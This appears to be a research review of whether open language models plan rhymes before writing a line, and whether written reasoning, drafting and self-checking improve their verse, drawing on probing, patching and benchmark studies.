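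The rhyme came eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight positions ahead did about as well as guessing from word frequency. In couplets, the probe at the newline did far better. It also beat a probe at the first token of the second line, by a margin that grew with model size. In Gemma 3, the margin rose from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama families, the margin was clear in the largest models but not in those of 8B or below.

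Patching gave different results. Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines and sampled 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the model switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the activations at one position in every layer.

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 1% |
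| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma 3 27B, patching the rhyme word stops changing the rhyme at around layer 30 of 62, and patching the newline starts to change it at about the same depth. At the best single layer, a newline patch changed the rhyme in 63% of lines, though with only five pairs of prompts, Ma and Rui put the true figure between 48% and 78%. Steering on a much larger set of lines gave the same pattern, with success rates of 85% to 95% at the newline over roughly ten layers.

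They traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. When they let only these heads carry the new rhyme from the first line's last word to the newline, the rhyme changed in 57% of lines, almost as often as when they patched the whole vector. Randomly chosen heads had no effect.

A probe can read rhyme information at the newline in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, but changing that information hardly affects the rhyme. These models take the sound directly from the rhyme word. Patching the newline leaves that word in place, so the models could still make some use of the newline but follow the rhyme word when the two conflict. Maar and colleagues found such redundancy in Gemma 3 27B. The model still rhymed well when they stopped later tokens from attending to the rhyme word alone or the newline alone, and it failed only when they blocked both.

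Ma and Rui did not test backward planning. They used patching prompts that already included the first few words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and scored only the line's rhyme. Their results show where a model gets the rhyme sound, but a model that gets it from the newline could still choose the rhyming word only when it reaches the end of the line.

Jacopin ran a similar patching test on Gemma 2 2B, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. The test used pairs of four-line poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third line. Jacopin copied the activations at the newline after that line from one poem to the other, in every layer, and had the model write the fourth line. The fourth line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases with the patch and 4 of 1,260 without it. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the test was large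 enough to detect a success rate of 1.4%.

This result fits what Ma and Rui found in small models. It does not contradict Maar and colleagues' claim that small models plan, because their steering worked at the rhyme word, while Jacopin patched only the newline.

### A rhyme sound or a chosen word

Claude 3.5 Haiku had active features for specific candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before it started the line. The evidence from open models is mostly about sounds. In Qwen3, Hanna and Ameisen found that separate features represent the vowel and the final consonant, so "-ayed" takes at least two. Maar and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night". It is active on the last word of the first line and on the newline after it, but not at the end of the second line, where no further rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the rhyming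 words but not to the newline.

Maar and colleagues also tried to steer models toward one word within a rhyme family. They collected first lines that led a model to end the second line on "night" at least 80% of the time, did the same for "light", and computed a steering vector from each set. They then applied the steering at the newline after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". It changed the chance of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, less than they achieved when steering between rhyme families. They suspect that planning for specific words emerges as models grow, but their documented experiment used only one test line and computed the vectors from a handful of lines.

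Probes do not settle whether open models plan their rhymes silently. Ma and Rui trained theirs to predict the exact last word, and measured both how often that word was among the probe's top five predictions and how often the top prediction rhymed. Because "night" and "light" are so common in poems, a probe that had detected only the sound "-ight" could often predict the last word even if the model had not yet picked it.

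Jacopin tested whether small models can hold a specific word at the newline, using three models of 0.6B to 2.6B parameters with openly available cross-layer transcoders. Jacopin injected a feature for a word at the newline and then had the model write the whole line, much as Lindsey and colleagues had done with "green" and "rabbit". In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" became the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, as in "Around the town, she went about", which keeps the original rhyme. The injection was strong enough to control the next word, but its effect was gone by the end of the line.

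Lindsey and colleagues worked back from a finished rhyme to the features that had contributed to it. Jacopin had no such tool for these transcoders and found these features by searching for ones that directly promote a rhyming word as output. Such a feature would be expected to act on the next word, and the search would miss a plan stored in some other form. Jacopin says the small models' results fail to recover the original finding but do not refute it. The patching test on Gemma 2 2B doesn't rely on features, so it is better evidence that this model does not keep its rhyme at the newline.

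A model can write a decent couplet without choosing the rhyme word early. If it keeps the sound "-ight" available, it can begin the line with whatever suits the subject and, near the end, move toward a phrase that finishes on "light" or "night". This falls between pure improvisation and the planning Lindsey and colleagues found in the carrot couplet. The sound can shape the last few words, but in the carrot couplet a word chosen in advance also changed the grammar of the line.

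### How widespread silent rhyme planning is

Maar and colleagues have good evidence that models from four families plan their rhymes, if planning only means that activations at the end of the first line influence a later rhyme and make some of the words before it fit that rhyme better. "Universal" is still a strong word for a result from 23 related models and one kind of short poem. They found the same general pattern when models answered questions. Steering a model toward a different answer changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" before the answer, although the attention heads that carried the rhyme played little part in this.

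There is little evidence that open models plan in the sense of settling on a particular ending and composing the whole line around it. Jacopin says Hanna and Ameisen reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3, but they themselves conclude that even the 14B model rarely plans several tokens ahead. Their strongest positive results come from choices such as "a" or "an" before a job title, where the model has to plan only one word ahead. The 14B model handled these consistently. The smallest models always chose "a", and those in between had features for the right job but often didn't use them.

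Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way models learn explains part of this. During early training, a model predicts each word of an existing text. If it fails to predict the "an" before "accountant", the text supplies "an" anyway, so the model is penalized little for planning badly. Training that has a model continue from its own words and scores the result could put more pressure on it to plan. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits with the better scores that Maar and colleagues found in instruction-tuned models.

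Within a family, larger models generally rhyme better and show more signs of planning. But the number of parameters cannot explain why Gemma 3 27B uses the newline while the larger Llama 3.1 70B does not. The way Gemma splits the end of a line into tokens cannot explain it either, since the smaller Gemma 3 models split it the same way and do not use the newline. Ma and Rui leave the cause open. Finding it would probably require comparing how the models were built and trained, not just testing larger ones.

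The models in all four studies wrote their lines without drafting, so the results describe what a model can prepare while reading the first line and composing the second. They may not apply to thinking mode, where a model can write down candidate rhymes before it starts the couplet.

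## What a model does when it drafts in writing, and what that could add

In thinking mode, a model can list rhymes for the carrot couplet, try a line and discard it before it answers. How much this helps depends on whether the model uses the chance to draft and check, and whether it can tell a good line from a bad one.

### The carrot couplet in drafts

The table shows how drafting could go after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". This is a constructed example, not model output.

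| Step | Reasoning text |
|---|---|
| List rhymes | For "grab it": rabbit, habit, inhabit, nab it, orbit |
| Choose one | Rabbits eat carrots, so end on "rabbit" |
| Write a line toward it | And ate the whole thing like a rabbit |
| Scan and count | and ATE the WHOLE thing LIKE a RAB-bit: four beats, but nine syllables instead of ten |
| Reject or revise | And ate the whole of it like a rabbit: four beats, ten syllables |
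| Copy out | And ate the whole of it like a rabbit |

The list mistakenly includes "orbit", which shares its last three letters with "rabbit" but has a different stressed vowel. A model that represents spelling more clearly than sound could easily propose it, and the same weakness could make the model miss the mistake in a later check. The list can also be too short. If it stops at "rabbit", the model never evaluates "habit".

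After choosing a rhyme word, a model still has to write a line that leads to it. "Rabbit" has to begin on the ninth syllable, and the open models that Hanna and Ameisen studied seldom planned more than two or three words ahead. An easy solution is to end the line with "like a rabbit", which fits almost any sentence. Claude 3.5 Haiku did this in several of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues steered, and the constructed line does it too.

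Writing seems likely to help most with counting, because the model can split the line into syllables and number them. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested a related skill, operations on letters and strings, and found that thinking did not reliably help. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 0.899 without thinking and 0.819 with it, while thinking made little difference to Gemma 4 31B's score. The paper attributes this to the models already being so good at these tasks that the reasoning text mostly added variation in how they presented the answer. A model that counts syllables badly may have more to gain, but it can also number them wrongly and accept a nine-syllable line as having ten.

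The revised line has its beats on the same syllables as the first line, which is a closer fit than Claude's own "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". But it describes what the man did with the carrot, not why he grabbed it, and it would still pass a check for rhyme, beats and syllables. "Since eating carrots was just his habit" has the same meter and gives a reason, but to find it the model would have to go back to its list and choose again.

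A model can fail even to copy its last draft into its final answer. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to draw objects out of keyboard characters, a task in which each draft is a complete piece that the model could improve. It rarely refined a draft and usually started again from scratch. The final answer often differed from the last draft in the reasoning, even when the model had labeled that draft as final. Sometimes the model wrote that it would change the drawing and then produced the same one again. A model could lose a good couplet in the same way, though this evidence comes from drawings rather than verse, and from a model released in early 2025.

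### When checking pays

Suppose a draft is right with probability $p$. The checker accepts a right draft at rate $s$ and a wrong one at rate $f$. Out of all drafts, a share $ps$ are right and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. An accepted draft is therefore right with probability

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

It is easier to see what the checker contributes if we write the same result as odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

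$$\text{odds after checking} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{s}{f}$$

Checking multiplies the odds that a draft is right by $s/f$, where $s$ is the share of right drafts the checker accepts and $f$ is the share of wrong drafts it accepts. If the two shares are equal, the ratio is 1 and checking doesn't improve the odds, however many drafts the model writes. If $f$ is larger than $s$, checking lowers the odds.

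For a couplet, $p$ is the chance that a draft meets every constraint at once. A model that gets rhyme, meter and meaning right 85% of the time each, independently, gets all three right about 61% of the time. With $p = 0.6$, if a check accepts 90% of right drafts ($s = 0.9$) and 30% of wrong ones ($f = 0.3$), an accepted draft is right about 82% of the time. If the check also accepts 90% of wrong drafts ($f = 0.9$), the figure stays at 60%.

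Researchers have measured checkers' error rates in mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers that developers use in training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, a language model acting as checker accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. The next table applies the formula to these rates, still with $p = 0.6$. The last column is 1 divided by the share of drafts that the checker accepts.

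| Checker | $s$ | $f$ | Accepted drafts that are right | Average number of drafts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 0.90 | 0.90 | 60% | 1.1 |
| Moderately good | 0.90 | 0.30 | 82% | 1.5 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 79% | 1.6 |
| Fixed rules on MATH-500 | 0.90 | 0 | 100% | 1.9 |

Accepting a bad line is worse than rejecting a good one, because the bad line ends up in the poem, while the rejection only means the model has to try again. This is why the rule-based checker gives the best result even though it rejects a tenth of the good answers. For rhyme, the checker could be a program with a pronouncing dictionary. Gupta and Joshi find that checkers built from language models mostly lean toward accepting, the more harmful error here, though they also report an exception that rejected 39% of right answers and accepted only 2% of wrong ones.

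A single round of selection by a checker also can't make up for a weak writer. If 20% of drafts are right, only 43% of those the moderately good checker accepts are right.

The formula assumes that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the particular fault in a draft. This assumption is doubtful when a model checks its own verse. If the model treats "orbit" as a rhyme for "grab it", it will propose the word, approve it, and do the same on the next attempt. For drafts with that fault, $f$ is close to 1, whatever its average across all drafts.

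### Models as judges of their own drafts

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much checking helps across 37 models and nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. It defines the gain as the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share that were right before checking. In the example above, the gain is 0.82 − 0.60, or 0.22. To test whether this formula predicts the actual gain, the researchers had 12 models generate answers until a checker accepted one, with a limit of ten attempts. Each model checked its own answers and those of every other model. The predicted and actual gains agreed better as the limit rose, which is expected because the formula describes the limiting case of many attempts.

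Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by models of a different family. Stronger models were *more* likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves. The same was true of answers that resembled their own, which suggests that models tend to miss the kinds of mistakes they usually make. Additional training in reasoning made the models better at solving problems but reduced what they gained from self-checking. This may be partly because they had already checked their work while solving the problem, which left little for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 family's solutions.

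Lu and colleagues also found larger gains on tasks like Sudoku, where checking a solution takes much less work than finding one, than on questions of fact, where both require the same knowledge. Verse involves both kinds of checking. Counting a line's syllables is far easier than composing a line of the right length, but judging whether two words rhyme takes the same knowledge of pronunciation as proposing the rhyme, so a model without that knowledge can't reliably check its rhymes.

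So far the model has only chosen among drafts. It could do better by finding and fixing what is wrong with a line, since the next draft would have a higher $p$ than the first. *Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested this with a writing task that has strict rules. Eight models had to write trick questions with an obvious but wrong answer and a single right one, without copying known examples. Three of the eight also judged the results. When a question failed, the model that wrote it had to explain the failure, give itself advice and try again.

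The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44% with a second attempt, but an independent second attempt with the same chance of success would have raised it to about 41%. For questions that the models invented from scratch, the closest case to writing a poem, the share rose from 17% to 28%, slightly less than the 31% expected from simple repetition. About 85% of the failed second attempts had the same kind of fault as the first, although the models knew which questions had failed. The reasoning models among the eight did no better. The judges were strict and agreed only moderately with human raters, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the models seem to have repaired little, and most of the gain seems to come from having a second try.

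*Human Perception at a Red Light*, a March 2026 essay on Gwern.net, describes many rounds of revision by a newer model, GPT-5.4 Pro. Its author had the model rewrite a free-verse poem by brainstorming ten versions, rating them, and scanning and revising the best three. Three other models then criticized the results, and GPT-5.4 Pro revised again. The author thought the poems improved, mostly in local details such as cadence and imagery, but called none of them great. In his view, the process addressed how well a line was written but never whether it should be there.

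One repair to the sonnet created a new fault. To bring back a child's shout from the original poem, the model replaced a line that ended "answer bright and bold" with one that ended "he shouts in bold". The new line still rhymes with "gold", but "in bold" describes print rather than a voice. GPT-5.4 Pro also rated the finished sonnet about level with another of its poems, which the author found clearly better. This is one person's judgment of three poems, and a human set up each round, so it doesn't show what the model would do on its own in thinking mode.

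### What reasoning traces contain

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, compared models' reasoning texts, or traces, from writing tasks with those from mathematics to find out why thinking helps so much more with the second. They used models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek families, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort passages of the traces into five patterns:

- setting subgoals, as in "first I'll do this, then that"
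- verifying an intermediate or final result
- backtracking after an error or a dead end
- working backward from the desired result
- summarizing what is done and what remains

On MATH-500, verification and backtracking contributed much to reaching right answers. On WritingBench, a set of more than 1,200 writing tasks from fiction to legal documents, the models mostly set subgoals and rarely verified or backtracked. They planned what to write and then wrote it, which for the carrot couplet would mean doing the first steps and skipping the scan.

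The benefit of thinking was correspondingly small. Each cell below gives the score without thinking, the score with thinking, and the relative change. HelloBench is a second writing benchmark, and AIME 25 is a difficult mathematics competition.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek V3.1 and R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | 71.2 → 71.8 (+0.8%) | 78.2 → 79.1 (+1.2%) | 78.8 → 79.0 (+0.3%) |
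| HelloBench | 71.9 → 72.2 (+0.4%) | 79.8 → 80.4 (+0.7%) | 77.4 → 78.0 (+0.7%) |
| MATH-500 | 86.8 → 96.4 (+11.1%) | 88.2 → 97.5 (+10.5%) | 92.2 → 98.8 (+7.2%) |
| AIME 25 | 20.9 → 67.3 (+221.5%) | 24.6 → 73.9 (+200.4%) | 43.9 → 87.5 (+99.3%) |

The range for mathematics, 7% to 221%, exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because a score of 21 has much more room to rise than a score of 72. MATH-500 is a fairer comparison because its scores also started high. Thinking still raised them by 7% to 11%, against roughly 1% or less for writing. Also, a mathematics score is the share of answers that are right, whereas a writing score is a model's rating of quality, which may hardly change when a writer corrects a small error.

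*COIG-Writer* (2025), a collection of Chinese creative writing with accounts of the thinking behind it, supports the finding about traces. Models not trained on the collection mostly just wrote, with very little deep reasoning. Training on it led them to mix writing, reasoning and self-reflection more evenly and to write better Chinese texts. But it also made their English creative writing worse, so a way of drafting learned in one language may not carry over to another.

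Even in mathematics, apparent checking often leaves the answer unchanged. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined what eight reasoning models wrote after their first complete answer to problems from five sets. More than 90% of these later passages only confirmed the answer the model already had, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The later passages took up between 17% and 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4% to 3.5%.

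Liu and colleagues credit verification and backtracking with much of the success in mathematics, but they count these patterns anywhere in a trace, including checks on the way to a first answer. Kang and colleagues count only what comes after a first answer. Both results can hold, because a model can gain a lot by catching an error in the middle of a calculation and very little by rereading the finished solution. When Kang and colleagues trained models on traces with more of these later passages, accuracy rose by about four points, nearly all of it from better first answers. If verse works the same way, listing and comparing rhymes before writing the first full line could matter more than rechecking that line afterward.

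Marjanović and colleagues describe a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1. Its traces restate the problem, work through to a first answer and then reconsider that answer, often many times. Some of these rounds try a new approach, but many recheck something the model has already settled, which the researchers call rumination. A long trace is therefore poor evidence that a model has tried many different drafts of a poem, since it could use thousands of tokens rechecking whether "rabbit" rhymes.

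### Training a model to revise

If writing traces lack verification and backtracking, a developer can try to train the model to do both. Liu and colleagues built their training examples with two models, a writer that produces a text and a judge that scores it against a list of criteria and explains its faults. The writer then restates this feedback as its own thinking, with phrases such as "Wait, I found that...", and rewrites the text. The procedure keeps a revision only if the judge's score rises, and it ends when the text reaches a target score or the procedure reaches its limit on rounds.

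The finished example joins the first draft and the successful reflections into one continuous trace, followed by the final text. A separate judge found the problems, but the trace reads as if a single model had noticed them all by itself. The examples therefore show good checking, which the trained model later has to do without the judge.

Liu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a reward strengthens the better ones, on another 5,000 tasks. They combined a reward for the answer, $R_a$, with a reward for the process, $R_p$:

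$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha) R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$R_a$ is 1 if the answer beats a reference text, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. $R_p$ is the average score over all passages of reflection. A passage scores +1 if it identifies a real problem, proposes a suitable revision, and the final text includes that revision. Otherwise it scores −1. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.25, so a winning answer whose reflections are all faulty receives −0.5, which is worse than the zero for a losing answer and strongly discourages superficial reflection.

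| Training of Qwen3-8B | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| None | 71.84 |
| Final texts only, without the thinking | 76.70 |
| Traces copied from a larger Qwen3 model | 78.82 |
| Traces with reflection and revision | 80.71 |
| Copied traces, then reinforcement learning | 80.22 |
| Reflection traces, then reinforcement learning | 82.22 |
| Reflection traces, then reinforcement learning with the process reward | 83.80 |

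The full method gained 12 points and brought a small model within about two points of GPT-5, which scored 85.87. Copied traces and ordinary reinforcement learning gave more than eight of those points. Reflection and revision added about three and a half, though some of that may be due to the judge, since the copied traces came without its feedback. This smaller gain is still several times what the untrained model gained from thinking.

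The process reward also shortened the traces by about 20% and raised the score for reflection quality from 0.660 to 0.805. The higher score is limited evidence of better reflection, because it uses the same three criteria as the reward. In a more independent comparison, when the trained model reflected, its text beat that of a model trained with copied traces and ordinary reinforcement learning in more than 55% of cases and lost in around 10%.

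Liu and colleagues sorted the useful revisions on WritingBench and found that about 70% improved general quality, such as clarity and depth, and 20% corrected facts or logic. Only 10.5% brought the text into line with an explicit requirement, such as a format rule. Fixing a missing rhyme or an extra syllable would fall into this last category. The judge's criteria emphasized general quality, so the model learned to revise for that. Training it to revise verse would probably require criteria for how the lines sound and a judge that can apply them.

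### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To find out what thinking adds, a researcher has to change only the thinking. The first requirement is to use the same weights. Of the three pairs that Liu and colleagues compared, only the Qwen3-8B pair meets it. They switched that model's thinking on and off with different system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The other two pairs each compare different models: Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct with a separately trained Thinking model, and DeepSeek V3.1 with R1-0528. A difference within either of these pairs could come from training as much as from reasoning text, and the training could make thinking look more or less useful than it is. For example, if the non-thinking model had more practice at writing, the comparison would understate what thinking contributes.

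The cleanest estimate from *R²-Write* is therefore the gain for Qwen3-8B, 0.8% on WritingBench and 0.4% on HelloBench. The other two pairs have similar figures, so the differences in training probably don't hide a large effect. But all of these models date from 2025, and newer ones may use their thinking differently.

Comparisons that use the same weights can also show large gains from thinking. *Do Large Language Models Perform Well on Comprehending Poetic Logic* (2026) tested several models on understanding modern Chinese poetry, with thinking on and off. With thinking on, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 18 points higher and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 11 points higher. The study also included GPT-5.1 without thinking and Gemini 3 Pro with it, but each was tested in only one mode, so their results can't show what thinking adds. The study measured understanding rather than writing, but a model also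 has to understand a poem to check whether a draft makes sense. Thinking may therefore help a model judge meaning even where it doesn't yet help it write better poems.

The prompt has to stay the same too, apart from whatever switches the mode. If only the thinking version is told to list rhymes and count syllables, that advice may account for the difference. A request to "work step by step" can lead a non-thinking model to draft in its visible answer, so that both versions are drafting.

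The number of attempts is harder to equalize. A thinking model may write five trial lines before it submits one, while a non-thinking model submits the first line it writes. If each attempt has a probability $p = 0.6$ of producing a good line, three independent attempts produce at least one about 94% of the time. The non-thinking model might do just as well if it wrote three couplets and the same checker picked the best. Liu and colleagues compare one answer from each mode of Qwen3-8B, which shows what a user gains by switching thinking on. To show that reasoning helps beyond the extra attempts, a researcher would also have to give the non-thinking version as many attempts, or as many tokens, and select among its answers in the same way.

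Even with all this fixed, the comparison is between two settings, and a model in thinking mode may not draft. The writing traces in *R²-Write* suggest that a model can fill its trace with goals and never write a trial line. A model can also write so much that it loses track of an instruction. A low score in thinking mode is therefore evidence against drafting only if the trace contains drafts.

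## Whether written reasoning improves rhyme

To finish the carrot couplet, a model has to come up with "rabbit", recognize that it rhymes with "grab it", and write a sensible line that ends on it. A model can do one of these and fail at another. When Maar and colleagues gave Gemma 2 9B the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", its endings included "a testament to stick" and "impervious to trick", which rhyme perfectly but make no sense.

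Most tests of rhyme measure only one of these abilities, and written reasoning doesn't help them all equally.

### Recognizing a rhyme

Plecháč, Šeļa and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Size Sensitivity in Unsupervised Rhyme Recognition*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to list the line-end words that rhyme in 100 poems in each of seven languages. The score falls when a model misses a rhyme or lists a false one, and 1 is perfect. On the English poems, the models scored 0.57 to 0.67. Two human experts agreed with each other at 0.88, and RhymeTagger, a fairly simple program that learns from word pairs that recur at line ends, scored 0.86.

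The models missed pairs that sound alike but look different, such as "praise" and "days", and they grouped "she", "blue", "glide" and "alone", which share only a final letter. They also sometimes applied a familiar rhyme scheme to a poem that didn't follow it, and so paired "head" with "stallion". Plecháč and colleagues point out that these models can write rhymed verse well. But their prompt asked for the list immediately, so the scores measure what models recognize without written reasoning.

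*Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) tests how models handle the sounds of Chinese, and it compares Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. In one task, the model had to pick which of four words sounded closest to a given word, so guessing would score 25%. When the right answer differed from the given word only in tone, thinking raised the 8B model's score from 41% to 97%. When it differed only in one opening consonant, which makes the two words rhyme, thinking raised the same model's score from 27% to just 38%, and the largest Qwen3 model's from 27% to 45%.

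The reasoning traces help explain the difference. In them, models usually write each word in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, and compare the parts. Words that differ only in tone have the same letters, so the match is easy to see, but a changed consonant can mislead the model. However, the task asks which word sounds closest, and some of the wrong options also share a vowel with the given word, so a model could notice the rhyme and still choose another word.

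In *LLMs Got Rhythm?*, Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina (2026) gave eight models pairs of rhyming lines in Modern Greek and asked what type of rhyme each pair contained. The type depends on whether the stress falls on the last, second-to-last or third-to-last syllable. The table shows how often each model named the right type when given a description of the types and when prompted to reason through the steps.

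| Model | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude 3.7 | 38.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 7.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 23.1% | 19.2% |
| Mistral Large | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.1% | 11.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.1% | 7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina's own figures don't support the "Reasoning Gap" they describe, in which Claude 3.7 does well by intuition while Claude 4.5, which they class as a reasoning model, reaches its best score only when prompted to reason. Claude 4.5 scored 53.8% with the plain prompt and matched that with step-by-step reasoning only when the prompt also included similar examples from their collection of Greek rhymes. Adding those examples to the plain prompt halved its score to 26.9%.

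The percentages also fit a test of 26 items, fewer than the 40 poems the study describes, so each item is worth almost four percentage points. Guessing among three types would score about a third, and most models did worse. The appendix records many answers as fragments such as "MISS", "IN" or "BETWEEN", so the scoring program probably failed to read some reasonable answers. GPT-4o's jump from 7.7% to 50% may therefore be due as much to the form of its answers as to better reasoning about sound.

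### Naming words that rhyme

*PhonologyBench* asked models for five words that rhyme with a given English word. The best model, GPT-4, got 57.6% right, and humans scored about 17 points higher. In *P-CoT*, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) used the same test to see whether a different prompt would help. They wrote short dialogues in which a teacher explains what a rhyme is and leads a student through an example. They put one, three or five of these dialogues in the prompt. For comparison, they gave the models the same examples without the dialogue. The table shows 5 of the 12 models, with scores for common and rare words.

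| Model | Common: plain prompt | Common: five examples | Common: five dialogues | Rare: plain prompt | Rare: five dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 74.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 57.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 77.3% | 83.2% | 38.2% | 51.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.6% | 57.6% | 71.2% | 40.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.7% | 39.7% | 62.9% | 17.5% | 37.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 26.8% | 27.9% | 78.8% | 12.0% | 36.2% |

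Humans scored 86.4% on common words and 60.4% on rare ones. With five dialogues, all 12 models improved on both kinds of word, while plain examples made little difference. The number of dialogues mattered for some models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score on rare words fell from 41.5% to 34.8% with one dialogue but rose to 58.8% with five.

Mistral 7B scored 32% with one dialogue and 72% with three. Two more short dialogues can't teach a model English pronunciation, so it must already have had the information for many of these rhymes and failed to use it. The dialogues may have helped by prompting it to reason, or simply by making clear what counts as a rhyme. Jang and colleagues compared prompts and did not test a thinking mode, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of the models they tested date from 2024, and newer ones may do as well without a dialogue.

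Yue and colleagues come closer to showing what written reasoning adds. They replaced every character in four-character Chinese idioms with a different character that sounds the same, then asked models to recover the original idioms. Qwen3-8B recovered 15% of them without written reasoning.

They then split the task into two separate prompts. The same model, still without thinking, wrote the correct pinyin for the nonsense characters 96% of the time and named the right idiom from its pinyin 83% of the time. Doing the two steps in sequence would succeed about 79% of the time, five times as often as answering directly. The model could do both steps but seldom combined them in a single pass. Thinking, which lets it write the pronunciation down first, raised Qwen3-8B's direct score to 56%, recovering much but not all of the loss.

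Finding a rhyme takes similar steps, from a word to its sound and from the sound to other words. A model may have learned common rhyming pairs directly, since words like "night" and "light" occur together in many poems. Writing out the sound should help more with words that rarely appear in verse.

### Chinese lines with one and two rhyming syllables

In the main rhyme test in *Phun-Bench*, the model receives a line from a song lyric and has to write another that rhymes with it, without reusing the rhyming characters. Only the last syllable has to rhyme in the easier version, while in the harder one each of the last two syllables has to rhyme with its counterpart. The prompt includes a table that sorts Mandarin vowel endings into 18 rhyme groups, and a program converts the answer to pinyin and checks that the groups match.

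| Qwen3 model | One syllable: thinking off | One syllable: thinking on | Two syllables: thinking off | Two syllables: thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 7% | 13% | 1% | 2% |
| 4B | 16% | 48% | 1% | 10% |
| 8B | 39% | 65% | 3% | 7% |
| 14B | 49% | 77% | 4% | 31% |
| 32B | 60% | 74% | 5% | 18% |
| 235B | 56% | 78% | 4% | 24% |

Thinking helped at every size. For one syllable, it added 14 to 32 points for models of 4B and up. For two syllables, no model got past 5% without thinking.

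DeepSeek's models show the same contrast more sharply. DeepSeek-V3, which answers without reasoning in writing first, succeeded 82% of the time with one syllable and 8% with two. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 97% of the time with one and 85% with two. The models' training also differs, so reasoning text may not explain the whole gap, but the rise from 8% to 85% is far larger than any in the general writing benchmarks.

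Producing two rhyming syllables silently is much more than twice as hard as producing one. If the two syllables were independent and each as easy as a single rhyme, DeepSeek-V3 would get both right about 67% of the time. The difficulty is probably that the two characters must fit their rhyme groups and also form a word or phrase together. A model that chooses the rhyme only near the end of the line, as Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen3, has little of the line left in which to set up such a phrase. A model that reasons in writing can list phrases that fit both sounds before it begins the line. DeepSeek-R1 gets both syllables right 85% of the time, close to the 94% expected if the two rhymes were independent.

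In one set of runs, however, thinking lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 40% to 13% for one syllable and from 5% to 2% for two. The model kept repeating the example lines, its own lines or single characters, and the few rhymes it produced looked accidental. Yue and colleagues could not explain this. They had run the model on their own machines. When they later tested the whole Qwen3 family through an online service, thinking raised the 8B model's score to 65%, as the table shows.

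The scores without thinking were almost the same in both sets of runs, so only the thinking mode behaved differently. Thinking had helped the locally run model a great deal with the idioms, so the model wasn't broken in general. The collapse shows that a long reasoning trace can fall into a loop and produce a worse result than answering at once. It is poor evidence that reasoning about rhyme does harm, because the model was hardly reasoning about rhyme.

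### Errors in the reasoning traces

Yue and colleagues read 91 failed traces from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, all from the two-syllable version. They found two main kinds of error. In the first, the model misidentifies the last or second-to-last character in a line, so it matches the wrong sounds. This is a counting error much like those models make with letters, and a model could avoid it by writing out the end of the line one character at a time.

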